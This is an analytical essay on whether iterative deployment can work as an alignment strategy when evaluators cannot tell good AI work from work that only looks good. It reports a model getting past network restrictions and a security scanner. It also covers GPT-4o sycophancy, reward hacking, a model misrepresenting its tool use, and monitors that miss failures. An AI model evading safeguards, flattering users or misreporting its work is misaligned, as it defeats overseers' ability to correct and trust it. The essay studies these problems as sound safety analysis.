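# What the evaluation gap means for iterative deployment as an alignment strategy

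## Learning alignment from deployed models, and the evaluation gap

Alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with what people intend and value. In iterative deployment, one strategy for alignment, a developer releases a model, watches what goes wrong when people use it, and applies the lessons to the next model. OpenAI has adopted this strategy by name, and Anthropic has described a similar one. Both approaches depend on someone noticing that a model has failed, but a model can produce work that is worse than it looks, and its users and reviewers may be unable to tell. How far iterative deployment can serve as an alignment strategy depends on how much a developer can still learn when this happens.

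### The case for learning from released models

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, is the main statement of the strategy. It starts from two pictures of how AI might progress. In a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until one abruptly becomes able to change the world. That system would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do cognitive work as well as a person. Developers get no realistic practice beforehand, so they can only rehearse for that moment and treat current systems with more caution than their capabilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model it initially withheld in 2019 for fear of malicious use.

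If AI development is continuous, AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. Each system resembles the one before it, so the current system is the best available source of lessons about the next. OpenAI now holds this view and concludes that deployment helps safety, because it expects real use to expose threats that laboratory work would miss and gradual release to give society time to adapt.

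The argument holds only if lessons transfer from one model to another, which requires the two to be alike in the respects that matter. OpenAI does not claim that they always will be. It warns against assuming "alignment by default", and it calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also foresees models too risky for ordinary release, which it might test in controlled settings or limit to trusted users. It might also release only tools the models had developed, rather than the models themselves.

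Some critics doubt that this condition will always hold. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, but doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that description. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts the strategy for present models but expects phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks iterative deployment can be great only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed OpenAI's account of its history. According to Nolan, he argued that the company was already practicing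 iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that its caution was not based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would let it keep releasing systems until somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Another objection is that iterative deployment inherently allows periodic failures, whose consequences could become more serious as systems become more capable. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches at OpenAI before he resigned, made this argument, which NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports second-hand. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that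 it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Trager and thezvi doubt that the lessons of one model will hold for the next, and Robinson thinks the lessons aren't worth what it takes to learn them. These objections apply even if every failure comes to light, so noticing failures is a separate problem that remains even if the critics are right.

OpenAI has since kept the strategy but added conditions to it. After a long-running model behaved in unwanted ways during internal use, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes that developers should have to demonstrate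 sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It puts monitoring first among the criteria because, it says, models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes a similar bet about early AGI systems, which it defines as having roughly human-expert ability in at least some important fields. The title refers to the bumpers along a bowling lane's gutters, which let even a badly aimed ball reach the pins. The essay expresses doubt that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt at it will succeed, so it proposes catching misalignment and fixing it.

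Developers fine-tune a pretrained model to be helpful, harmless and honest. During fine-tuning they run alignment audits using many methods in parallel, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If an audit turns up a warning sign, the developers look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. Once a model appears well aligned, they release it and monitor it, and if a substantial warning sign appears in use, they return to looking for a cause. In a modest example of this process, Anthropic evaluated partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning that the model was collecting reward without doing the task as intended. Adjusting the fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not remove it.

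The hypothesis is that, after a reasonably small number of rounds, this cycle will probably produce a model that sets off no more warnings, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The argument depends mostly on the second step. The absence of warnings is good evidence of alignment only if the audits would have detected misalignment. Anthropic explicitly assumes that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal the misalignment in time. It also admits that the approach means largely giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that heavy reuse of the same tests can undermine those tests.

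In its post, OpenAI stresses learning from real use, while Anthropic looks for problems mostly before release and treats monitoring in deployment as a second line of defence. This difference in timing matters little for a failure that nobody recognises.

### The feedback loop, step by step

Both plans contain a cycle of five steps: deploy a model, notice a failure, trace its cause, correct it, and recheck the correction in the next model. Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a forty-page lease and asks for a one-page summary that includes every deadline. The summary is clear and well organised, but it omits a clause on page 31 that renews the lease for a year unless the tenant gives ninety days' notice.

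Deployment exposed the model to this lease, which no tester at the company had seen. The company would learn of the failure only if the tenant or somebody else noticed that the summary left out a deadline and reported it. Engineers could then trace the cause. The model may lose track of details in long documents, in which case it needs more practice with them. Or the people who graded summaries during training may have given high marks to whatever looked complete, without opening the leases. The company would then need graders who check summaries against the source. To test the correction, it would give the next model a batch of leases with known awkward clauses, count the omissions, and watch whether complaints fall.

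In this case the loop probably stalls because the tenant doesn't notice the omission. Finding it would mean reading all forty pages, which the tenant wanted the summary to avoid. The tenant learns what was left out months later, when the lease renews, and even then may not connect it with the summary. By then the company may have trained a successor. If the model had written the summary in the wrong language, the tenant would have noticed immediately, although that error would have done far less harm.

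Both errors are quality failures, meaning work that is wrong, incomplete or worse than its presentation suggests. The omission becomes an unnoticed failure if no user, reviewer or monitor detects it in time to affect the next model. The detection rate is the share of failures of a given kind that evaluators notice. If they notice 1 per cent of 1,000 missing deadlines and 90 per cent of 1,000 summaries in the wrong language, and report everything they notice, the company receives 10 reports about deadlines and 900 about language. It would reasonably work on the language problem. A later fall in reports about deadlines would also be hard to interpret, because either the number of failures or the detection rate could have dropped.

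### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how good a model's work is and how good its evaluators can tell it is. Let *q* stand for the actual quality of a piece of work and *j* for the quality that its evaluators judge it to have. The gap is then *j* − *q*, and a positive gap means that the work looks better than it is. (A negative gap is possible too, for instance when a reviewer marks down a correct answer that he does not understand.)

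The size of the gap depends on the judge and the task as well as the model. The gap in the lease summary is wide for a tenant with five minutes, but it nearly vanishes for a property lawyer with the lease and a free afternoon. A calculator can confirm the answer to a sum, but hard-to-check tasks have no automatic test of success, and human judgement on them is slow, disputed or systematically wrong. Legal advice and the design of a research programme are often hard to check in this way.

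A different problem often goes by a similar name. Test conditions never quite match real use, so a model may do well in a company's evaluations and badly once deployed. OpenAI means this mismatch when it writes of narrowing "the gap between evaluation and deployment". A company would face it if it had tested its chatbot only on four-page leases and tenants then began to upload forty-page ones.

Deployment is a good remedy for the mismatch because it replaces artificial conditions with real ones and gives anyone able to recognise the failure a chance to see it. It helps much less with the evaluation gap. The tenant in the example is a real user with a real lease, who reads the faulty summary and cannot tell that it is wrong. Releasing the model to a million more tenants mostly adds people who cannot tell either, though it makes it more likely that one of them is a property lawyer who can.

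### How training brings the gap into the model

The evaluation gap matters during training as well as after release, because developers commonly use human ratings to shape a model's behaviour, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version of RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B rises with *r*(A) − *r*(B). The developers then adjust the original model, over many rounds, to produce answers with higher scores.

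This procedure does not use the actual quality *q*. Training raises *j*, and it raises *q* only to the extent that the raters can tell good work from bad. Where they cannot, a list of deadlines that only looks complete earns as much reward as one that is complete. In its safety post, OpenAI acknowledges that human feedback is imperfect and describes "reward hacking" as exploiting human error. It also reports that critiques written by AI can help people notice flaws during RLHF.

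Inner misalignment means that a model has learned to pursue something other than what its developers meant to teach. This can happen because different aims may produce the same behaviour on the training examples. "List every deadline" and "write a list that a grader will accept as complete" lead to the same list for short leases that graders check carefully, but to different lists for long leases that nobody checks. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on the general difficulty that models meet situations increasingly unlike those of their training, and can fail to generalise to them from the values that training reinforced. Some writers use the term more narrowly, for a model whose aims depart from the reward itself, and would call the graders' mistake a fault in the reward. In the broad sense used here, a model that has learned to please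 graders at the expense of the work is misaligned whether or not the reward was at fault.

### Why poor work may go unnoticed

If the summary omits the renewal clause and nobody notices, quite different histories could lie behind the omission.

The model may be unable to keep track of every detail over forty pages, in which case it would probably miss the clause even if the tenant asked about renewal directly. The tenant can't tell from the summary's confident tone that something is missing, since the model writes in much the same tone when it is right.

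Alternatively, the model may have learned to try to look successful. It could find the clause if asked directly, but its training rewarded tidy pages that read as complete, so it produced one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking. A model can have it without planning to deceive the tenant or trying to hide the clause.

In deliberate concealment, by contrast, a model knowingly hides its aims or behaviour from its overseers. Researchers call this "scheming" when the model does it in pursuit of a hidden goal. Anthropic worries in particular about sabotage, in which a model interferes with its own safety measures, and sandbagging, in which it hides dangerous capabilities.

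A direct question about renewal would help an investigator tell missing ability from the other explanations. Telling a bad habit from a bad intention is harder, since both can produce the same summary. Anthropic concedes that behavioural evaluations offer "no crisp distinction between errors and intentional patterns of bad behavior". Still, missing ability and apparent-success-seeking are enough to stop the feedback loop at the noticing step, so the evaluation gap is a problem for iterative deployment even if no model ever schemes.

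A model's lack of skill can be an alignment problem as well as a product-quality problem. OpenAI defines misalignment as any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, which is broad enough to include the missing deadline. A more practical reason to treat lack of skill as an alignment problem is that Anthropic expects to hand important parts of alignment research to AI systems of about human-expert level. If some of that research is unsound and its reviewers cannot tell, the mistakes go into the methods that are supposed to make the next model safe.

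### The hope for early warning

Much of the optimism about iterative deployment rests on the hope that misalignment will appear first in weak systems, which are bad at hiding it and can do limited damage, so that developers have time to learn how to fix it. Anthropic's argument that detection is tractable draws on this idea. The company had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. It also says that to slip past half a dozen bumpers, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its internal representations and its written reasoning, under red-teaming that can manipulate its inputs and internal states. The model would also have to tell real opportunities from artificial tests, and do all this without being much more capable than the people who spot-check its work.

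The argument is fairly persuasive about deliberate concealment by models at that level, because hiding is a skill and a weak model should be bad at it. But a weak model can also fail unnoticed without trying to hide anything, as in the lease example. If the model cannot keep track of the renewal clause, there is no harmful intention for an interpretability tool to find. The model does not need to tell tests from real use, because it makes the same omission in both. Its written reasoning may show only an honest attempt at the task. Spot checks remain useful, but only if the checker can recognise the omission.

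Apparent-success-seeking is a less clear case. The model has learned this tendency, so an audit of its internal workings might detect it even when a reader of its summaries could not. The model's written reasoning might also mention what a grader will accept. The reward hacking in Claude 3.7 is some evidence that developers can catch related behaviour early, but it comes from coding tasks, where an evaluator can run the program. It is weaker evidence about legal advice or research plans.

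The hope is still reasonable for tasks that people can judge. Weak models fail at these tasks often and visibly, so developers can learn a lot from them. Anthropic expects its own strategy to weaken once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, when the problems behind scalable oversight become serious. Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. The lease example suggests that some of the trouble starts much earlier. A patient reader could have done better than the chatbot, and the omission went unnoticed because the tenant did not intend to read the lease.

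## What deployment reveals and what it misses

The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI. At least twice, people using its models exposed failures that its tests had missed, and the company has described both cases in enough detail to follow what it did.

### A long-running model in internal use

In 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's July 2026 account, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered.

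In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on OpenAI's internal chat. Instead, it spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have kept it off outside networks, then posted the results to a public code repository, following the benchmark's submission rules. Earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it, and several later record-setting entries built on its method.

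On another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was meant to solve, and tried to get hold of them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, it found a way around the scanner. The model said it was doing this in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new evaluations. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A new monitor reviewed each session as a whole, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor could pause the session and alert the user, who decided whether to continue.

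OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

Here the feedback loop did roughly what its advocates hope for, although OpenAI rechecked its corrections in the same project and has not yet shown that they carry over to a successor model. The replay is modest evidence. OpenAI gives no detection rates and notes that a replayed task won't always lead the model to the same misconduct. Every replayed task also came from a failure that somebody had already noticed, so the test could not show how many others had gone undetected.

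The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". By that standard, training the model to remember its instructions is the most promising of OpenAI's fixes, because it addresses a cause. The monitor limits the damage from causes that nobody has identified yet.

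### The GPT-4o update

The earlier episode involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. An update made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of two post-mortems, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

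Before release, the automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process didn't test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

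The rollout began on a Thursday and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and some posted alarming examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats one from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, called the fault a big story and had already heard from several journalists. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

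In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and let more users test models before release. It went further in the second, committing to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and said hands-on testing should count for more in the final decision.

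The company noticed the fault and started to reverse it within about four days. The suddenness of the change probably helped, because many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. Screenshots of its absurd praise were also easy for anyone to understand. A milder version of the problem seems to have attracted much less attention. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that this had been happening for some time before the update. The post mortem's author did not know how often it happened.

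Users approved of the model in the A/B test but then complained about it in public. One explanation is that users usually rate a single reply, and a flattering reply is pleasant. They may need to see several conversations, or somebody else's, to realise that the model praises everything.

### How failures reach the developer

Ratings and complaints are two ways a developer can learn about a failure. Each depends on something else happening first, and misses any quality failure where that doesn't happen.

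| Channel | What has to happen first | Quality failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | A user judges the work and presses a button | Errors the user cannot see, and flaws the user enjoys |
| Complaints | A user notices a problem, blames the model and takes the trouble to write | Errors that look like bad luck, or like the model's normal standard |
| Usage figures | Users change their habits, for instance by leaving or asking again | Poor work that satisfies people |
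| Automated monitors | A monitoring model recognises something its instructions cover | Mistakes the monitor would also make |
| Staff use | An employee meets the failure in the released version, on a task they can judge | Failures in fields that staff do not know well |
| Incident reports | Somebody recognises an event as an incident and reports it | Bad work that causes no event |

**User ratings.** *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1 to 3 per cent for the share of users who leave ratings. In the example of the 1,000 lease summaries with missing deadlines, 10 tenants notice the omission. If 3 per cent of tenants leave a rating whether or not they have noticed, the company should expect 0.3 ratings from those 10 and about 30 from the 990 who think the summary is fine. Tenants who find an error are probably more likely to leave a rating, but even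 if all 10 did, favourable ratings would outnumber theirs by three to one, and the company would conclude that tenants liked the summaries.

Developers can collect signals from more people by observing what they do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* recorded users' mouse movements and gaze, with their consent, and trained models to produce the kind of response users tended to move their pointers toward. Human annotators gave these responses higher scores. A developer could learn a lot from this method about what people read and prefer, but might not learn whether a response leaves something out, because a tenant may study an incomplete list of deadlines as closely as a complete one.

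Users also react during the conversation, by correcting the model or repeating a request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to use these reactions to improve a model. Including the content of the users' feedback improved its performance on short benchmark questions, but not on longer, more complex ones.

Users often give no reaction that could be used. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures, and it found them in 63 per cent of the conversations. In 79 per cent of those cases, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Only 12 per cent of the failures were clearly visible, and the rest were mixed. The lease example is closest to what they call the confidence trap, in which the model confidently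 states something false and the user accepts it. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), in setting out their definitions, says that "the interaction looks successful".

The 79 per cent figure includes failures that users may have noticed but didn't mention. In the most common kind of invisible failure, the user leaves, and some users surely left because they had seen the problem. Most of the conversations also contained only one user message, so the user wrote nothing after seeing the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50 per cent. Potts and Sudhof report that a second AI annotator agreed with the first on 94 per cent of labels. This suggests that the labels are consistent, but two models can overlook the same mistake.

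Four newer models also answered 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent, though one of the four models also did the labelling. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this result is weaker than it seems because these were single exchanges with no user present to object.

A complaint takes more effort than a rating, but it can be much more informative. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how complaints in the spring of 2026 led the company to discover three faults in its coding product. In March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. A few weeks later it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. In April it instructed the model to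 write less, which turned out to harm its coding.

Anthropic had missed all this in its own checks. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by staff. Weeks of testing had shown no problem with the instruction to write less, and Anthropic found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the investigation. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

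Unlike the tenant, these users had worked with the product for weeks and could tell that it had become worse. If Claude had been forgetful since its release, they might have assumed that was normal. Many of them also worked on software, where a program that fails to run gives the user something definite to report. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which they attribute to the ease of checking the work and the users' expertise.

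Usage figures cover every user, including those who never rate answers or complain, but they are hard to interpret. Someone who closes the chat after one answer may be satisfied or exasperated. Sycophancy can make the figures look better, since people may return to a model that flatters them. In the GPT-4o test, usage patterns were among the measures that failed to reveal the sycophancy.

**Automated monitors.** Another model can read far more of a system's work than people can. The news article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitor that had reviewed tens of millions of sessions by OpenAI's internal coding agents. It caught every incident that employees had reported, and others they had not. The problems it found most often were circumvention of restrictions, deception and concealed uncertainty, each in less than 1 per cent of traffic.

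A monitor can still find only the problems it is able to recognise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared models' attempts to revise faulty answers with and without feedback. Some answers had deliberately planted faults, and others came from real conversations in which the user had objected. Models given the feedback fixed the fault significantly more often. When a model could not improve its answer without feedback, a strong model acting as judge often failed to recognise the corrected version as better. Users sometimes know things about their own request that no monitor can work out from the text, so a developer that replaced their complaints with automated review would lose that information.

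**Staff use.** Employees can inspect a model's work closely and talk directly to the engineers who built it. But they are a small and unusual group of users, and they may not be using quite the same product as the public. Anthropic's staff failed to reproduce the 2026 bug partly because an unrelated internal experiment interfered. The company has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version. That would do little to catch the problem with the lease summary unless an employee was renting a flat and read the whole contract.

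Incident reports tend to capture visible failures, such as a model posting something on a public site, and miss those that people don't recognise, such as a plausible but mistaken memo. People also fail to report incidents they could recognise, as the extra cases found by OpenAI's monitor indicate, perhaps because they are busy or assume that somebody else has already mentioned the problem.

### Failures that are late or hard to trace

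Some failures, like the missed renewal clause, are discovered too late to help with the next model. Leaded petrol is a standard analogy for this in writing about alignment. Lead made engines run more smoothly, which drivers noticed at once, but the harm to people's minds accumulated over many years. Detecting that harm in a test would have required exposing a large population for decades, which is roughly what the sale of leaded petrol did. Similarly, a tutoring chatbot that gives away answers too readily might produce excellent homework long before exam results showed that pupils were learning less. Releasing the chatbot to more pupils would not make the exams come any sooner. The developer would need to decide in advance to track the pupils' results, much as a software team might track accepted code that somebody later has to undo.

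Waiting for deployment to reveal problems helps only if somebody knows what to look for. Suppose a model designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build at home. It works as promised, and its first owner publishes the plans, but nobody has asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of how well it generates electricity would not lead anyone to ask. People could ask another model what to worry about, but that would help only if they could check its answer.

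Deployment can also reveal questions that evaluators had not thought to ask. OpenAI said that one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o episode was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. But the episode also shows that knowing what to ask is not enough. People at OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk, yet the company had no test that could have held up the release.

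A developer may also hear about a failure without being able to find its source. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, and eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

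The first bug had initially sent 0.8 per cent of one model's requests to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, in part because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

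More reports would have helped somewhat, but the engineers mainly needed a way to link existing reports to recent changes in the system. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on the live product and better debugging tools. None of these would find a failure that produced no complaints and that the evaluations could not detect.

### Whether a failure needs to cause a stir

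The failures in OpenAI's two accounts were easy to notice. The long-running model posted on a public site and ran into a security scanner, and GPT-4o's flattery became a news story. This suggests that deployment mostly reveals failures that cause a visible event or a public reaction, and a subtly mistaken analysis would cause neither.

The pattern has exceptions. Anthropic's 2026 bug caused a fairly subtle loss of quality, and OpenAI's monitor found misconduct that no employee had reported. The most important exception is in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and grader models counted the known kinds.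 After the newer model's release, the graders counted the known kinds again in real traffic.

One behaviour that Williams and colleagues studied was "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had carried out a search. A user who received a correct sum would have no reason to suspect anything. The researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have caught the behaviour before release. In real traffic from the later GPT-5.4, their graders found that the model misrepresented what work it had completed in about 259 of every 100,000 replies and fabricated facts in about 322. Failures like these can occur without causing any event or public reaction.

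So a developer can find quiet failures if it looks for them, but the evidence is less encouraging for failures that are hard to judge. Williams and colleagues caution that finding calculator hacking is only limited evidence of what their audit can detect, because it was a single, relatively common behaviour. They had previously validated their graders, but acknowledge that the measurements may be imperfect. They checked their forecasts mainly by comparing them with the rates that the same graders found after release. If the graders cannot detect some kind of mistake, it will be missing from both figures, and the forecast will look accurate.

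In each of these exceptions, there was also something to compare the model's work with. A grader could compare GPT-5.1's account of a search with the record of what its browser had done. Anthropic's users could compare Claude with its performance a few weeks earlier. Deception may show up in a model's written reasoning, which Williams and colleagues gave their graders when looking for misaligned behaviour. (On a public set of conversations, withholding the reasoning made the forecasts only slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant, though they expect its importance to vary with the type of misbehaviour.)

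A charity might ask a model whether its tutoring scheme has raised exam marks. The model compares pupils who completed the scheme with pupils who never joined, and reports an improvement of six marks. But many of the weakest pupils dropped out halfway through, so the comparison makes the scheme look better than it is. The model opened every file it claims to have opened, and its arithmetic is right. Its reasoning reads as a sincere attempt to answer the question, and last year's model would have made the same comparison. The charity is pleased and gives the answer a thumbs-up.

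A statistician would probably ask about the pupils who dropped out, and a capable monitor told to look for methodological errors might too. But someone would first have to decide that the report was worth checking, and it had received no complaints and one good rating.

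## How repeated correction can hide failures

If the developer trains its next model on user ratings, the charity's thumbs-up will reinforce the flawed comparison and make the next model more likely to repeat it. A developer that ignores ratings still chooses what to fix mostly from the failures that people report. Over several rounds, easily noticed failures become rare while the others persist, so complaints can fall steeply while the work improves much less.

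### Three rounds of correction

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model does 1,000 pieces of work, of which 100 contain an obvious failure and another 100 contain a subtle one. Evaluators notice 80% of the obvious failures and 5% of the subtle ones, and they report everything they notice. They report 80 obvious failures and 5 subtle ones, or 85 of the 200.

The developer corrects the model and gives the new version another 1,000 pieces of similar work. The developer can only work on failures it hears about, so suppose that each round removes a share of each kind of failure equal to 0.6 times that kind's detection rate. Each round then removes 48 per cent of the obvious failures and 3 per cent of the subtle ones. After *n* rounds, 100 × 0.52ⁿ obvious failures and 100 × 0.97ⁿ subtle failures remain.

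After three rounds, about 14 obvious failures and 91 subtle ones remain. The number of failures has fallen from 200 to about 105, and reports have fallen from 85 to about 16. Correction has been worthwhile, removing nearly half of the failures, but a developer who watched only the reports would think it had removed four-fifths of them. The developer would also have little to guide further work, because the 91 subtle failures produce fewer than five reports. At 3 per cent a round, halving their number would take about 23 rounds.

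The evaluators are as skilled as they were at the start, but the share of all failures they notice has fallen from 42.5 per cent to 15 per cent because most of the failures they were good at noticing are gone.

This version of the example is also rather hopeful, because it assumes that a corrected failure disappears.

### The software executive

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, imagines a software executive who pays developers a bonus for changes that lower the rate of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that raise it. This may get some bugs fixed, but the developers also learn to suppress error messages, so the program fails silently. The dashboard looks better while customers have the same trouble as before, and their experience probably gets worse as undetected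 problems pile up.

Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way. Rewarding whatever people approve of fixes some problems, but it also selects for mistakes that people systematically overlook. This happens even with weak models, because it doesn't require the model to be clever. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes because it is the only one he knows of that makes problems less visible.

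Wentworth also worries about other kinds of training. An organisation building AGI might foresee some problems, try to train them away without dealing with their causes, and leave them harder to notice. The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about patching symptoms, but Wentworth adds that the patch can change what the symptom looks like.

A second invented example shows how this could happen without any intention to hide. Suppose a model attempts the same task 100 times. It is obviously wrong in 60 attempts, subtly wrong in 20 and right in 20. A rater rejects the 60 and approves the other 40. If training makes the model produce more of what the rater approved, in the same proportions, then 30 right answers and 30 subtly wrong ones replace the 60 obvious failures.

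That share depends on how often the approved attempts are correct. If 38 of the 40 had been correct, only 3 of the 60 obvious failures would have turned into subtle ones. Repeated correction should therefore hide the most failures on tasks that the model usually gets wrong and that people find hard to check. After many rounds of such training, a model might well show the apparent-success-seeking that Ryan Greenblatt describes.

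Now suppose the same thing happens to the 1,000 pieces of work, so that half of the obvious failures removed in each round become subtle ones.

| Rounds of correction | Reports, if corrected failures disappear | True failures, if corrected failures disappear | Reports, if half become subtle | True failures, if half become subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 200 | 85 | 200 |
| 1 | 46 | 149 | 48 | 173 |
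| 2 | 26 | 121 | 28 | 157 |
| 3 | 16 | 105 | 18 | 147 |

After three rounds the true totals differ by about 41 failures, but the developer sees a difference of only two reports. That difference could easily be due to chance, or to a small error in the developer's estimate of what share of failures evaluators notice. If corrected failures did disappear, but evaluators noticed 7.5 per cent of subtle failures rather than 5, the developer would also receive about 18 reports. Even if every obvious failure removed became a subtle one, reports would still fall to about 20, while the true total would fall only from 200 to 188.

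The number of unnoticed failures is more revealing. At the start, 115 of the 200 failures go unnoticed. After three rounds, that number is about 90 if all corrected failures disappear and about 129 if half of them become subtle instead. With these numbers, if more than about a third of the corrected failures become subtle, people unknowingly rely on more faulty work than they did before correction began, even though total failures have fallen.

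Real failures don't divide neatly into two kinds, and detection rates change as reviewers gain experience or come to trust a model too much. A developer might also understand one subtle failure well enough to prevent hundreds like it, and subtle failures would then fall much faster than 3 per cent a round. The example shows only that a fall in reports is compatible with very different changes in the quality of the work.

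### Whether fixing or hiding wins

Wentworth considers the objection that companies create incentives like the executive's all the time, and people have survived them. He replies that large organisations do hide problems at every level, often without anyone consciously trying to, and that the public usually learns of an important problem only after a disaster. He thinks such problems haven't killed everyone only because 20th-century technology made that hard to do.

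This explains how people could have survived many hidden problems, but it doesn't show that repeated correction usually hides failures more than it fixes them. Many companies with bad incentives still improve their products, partly because customers can complain when a program crashes, whatever the dashboard shows. RLHF most resembles the executive's scheme when users can't discover a failure on their own, as with the tenant's lease.

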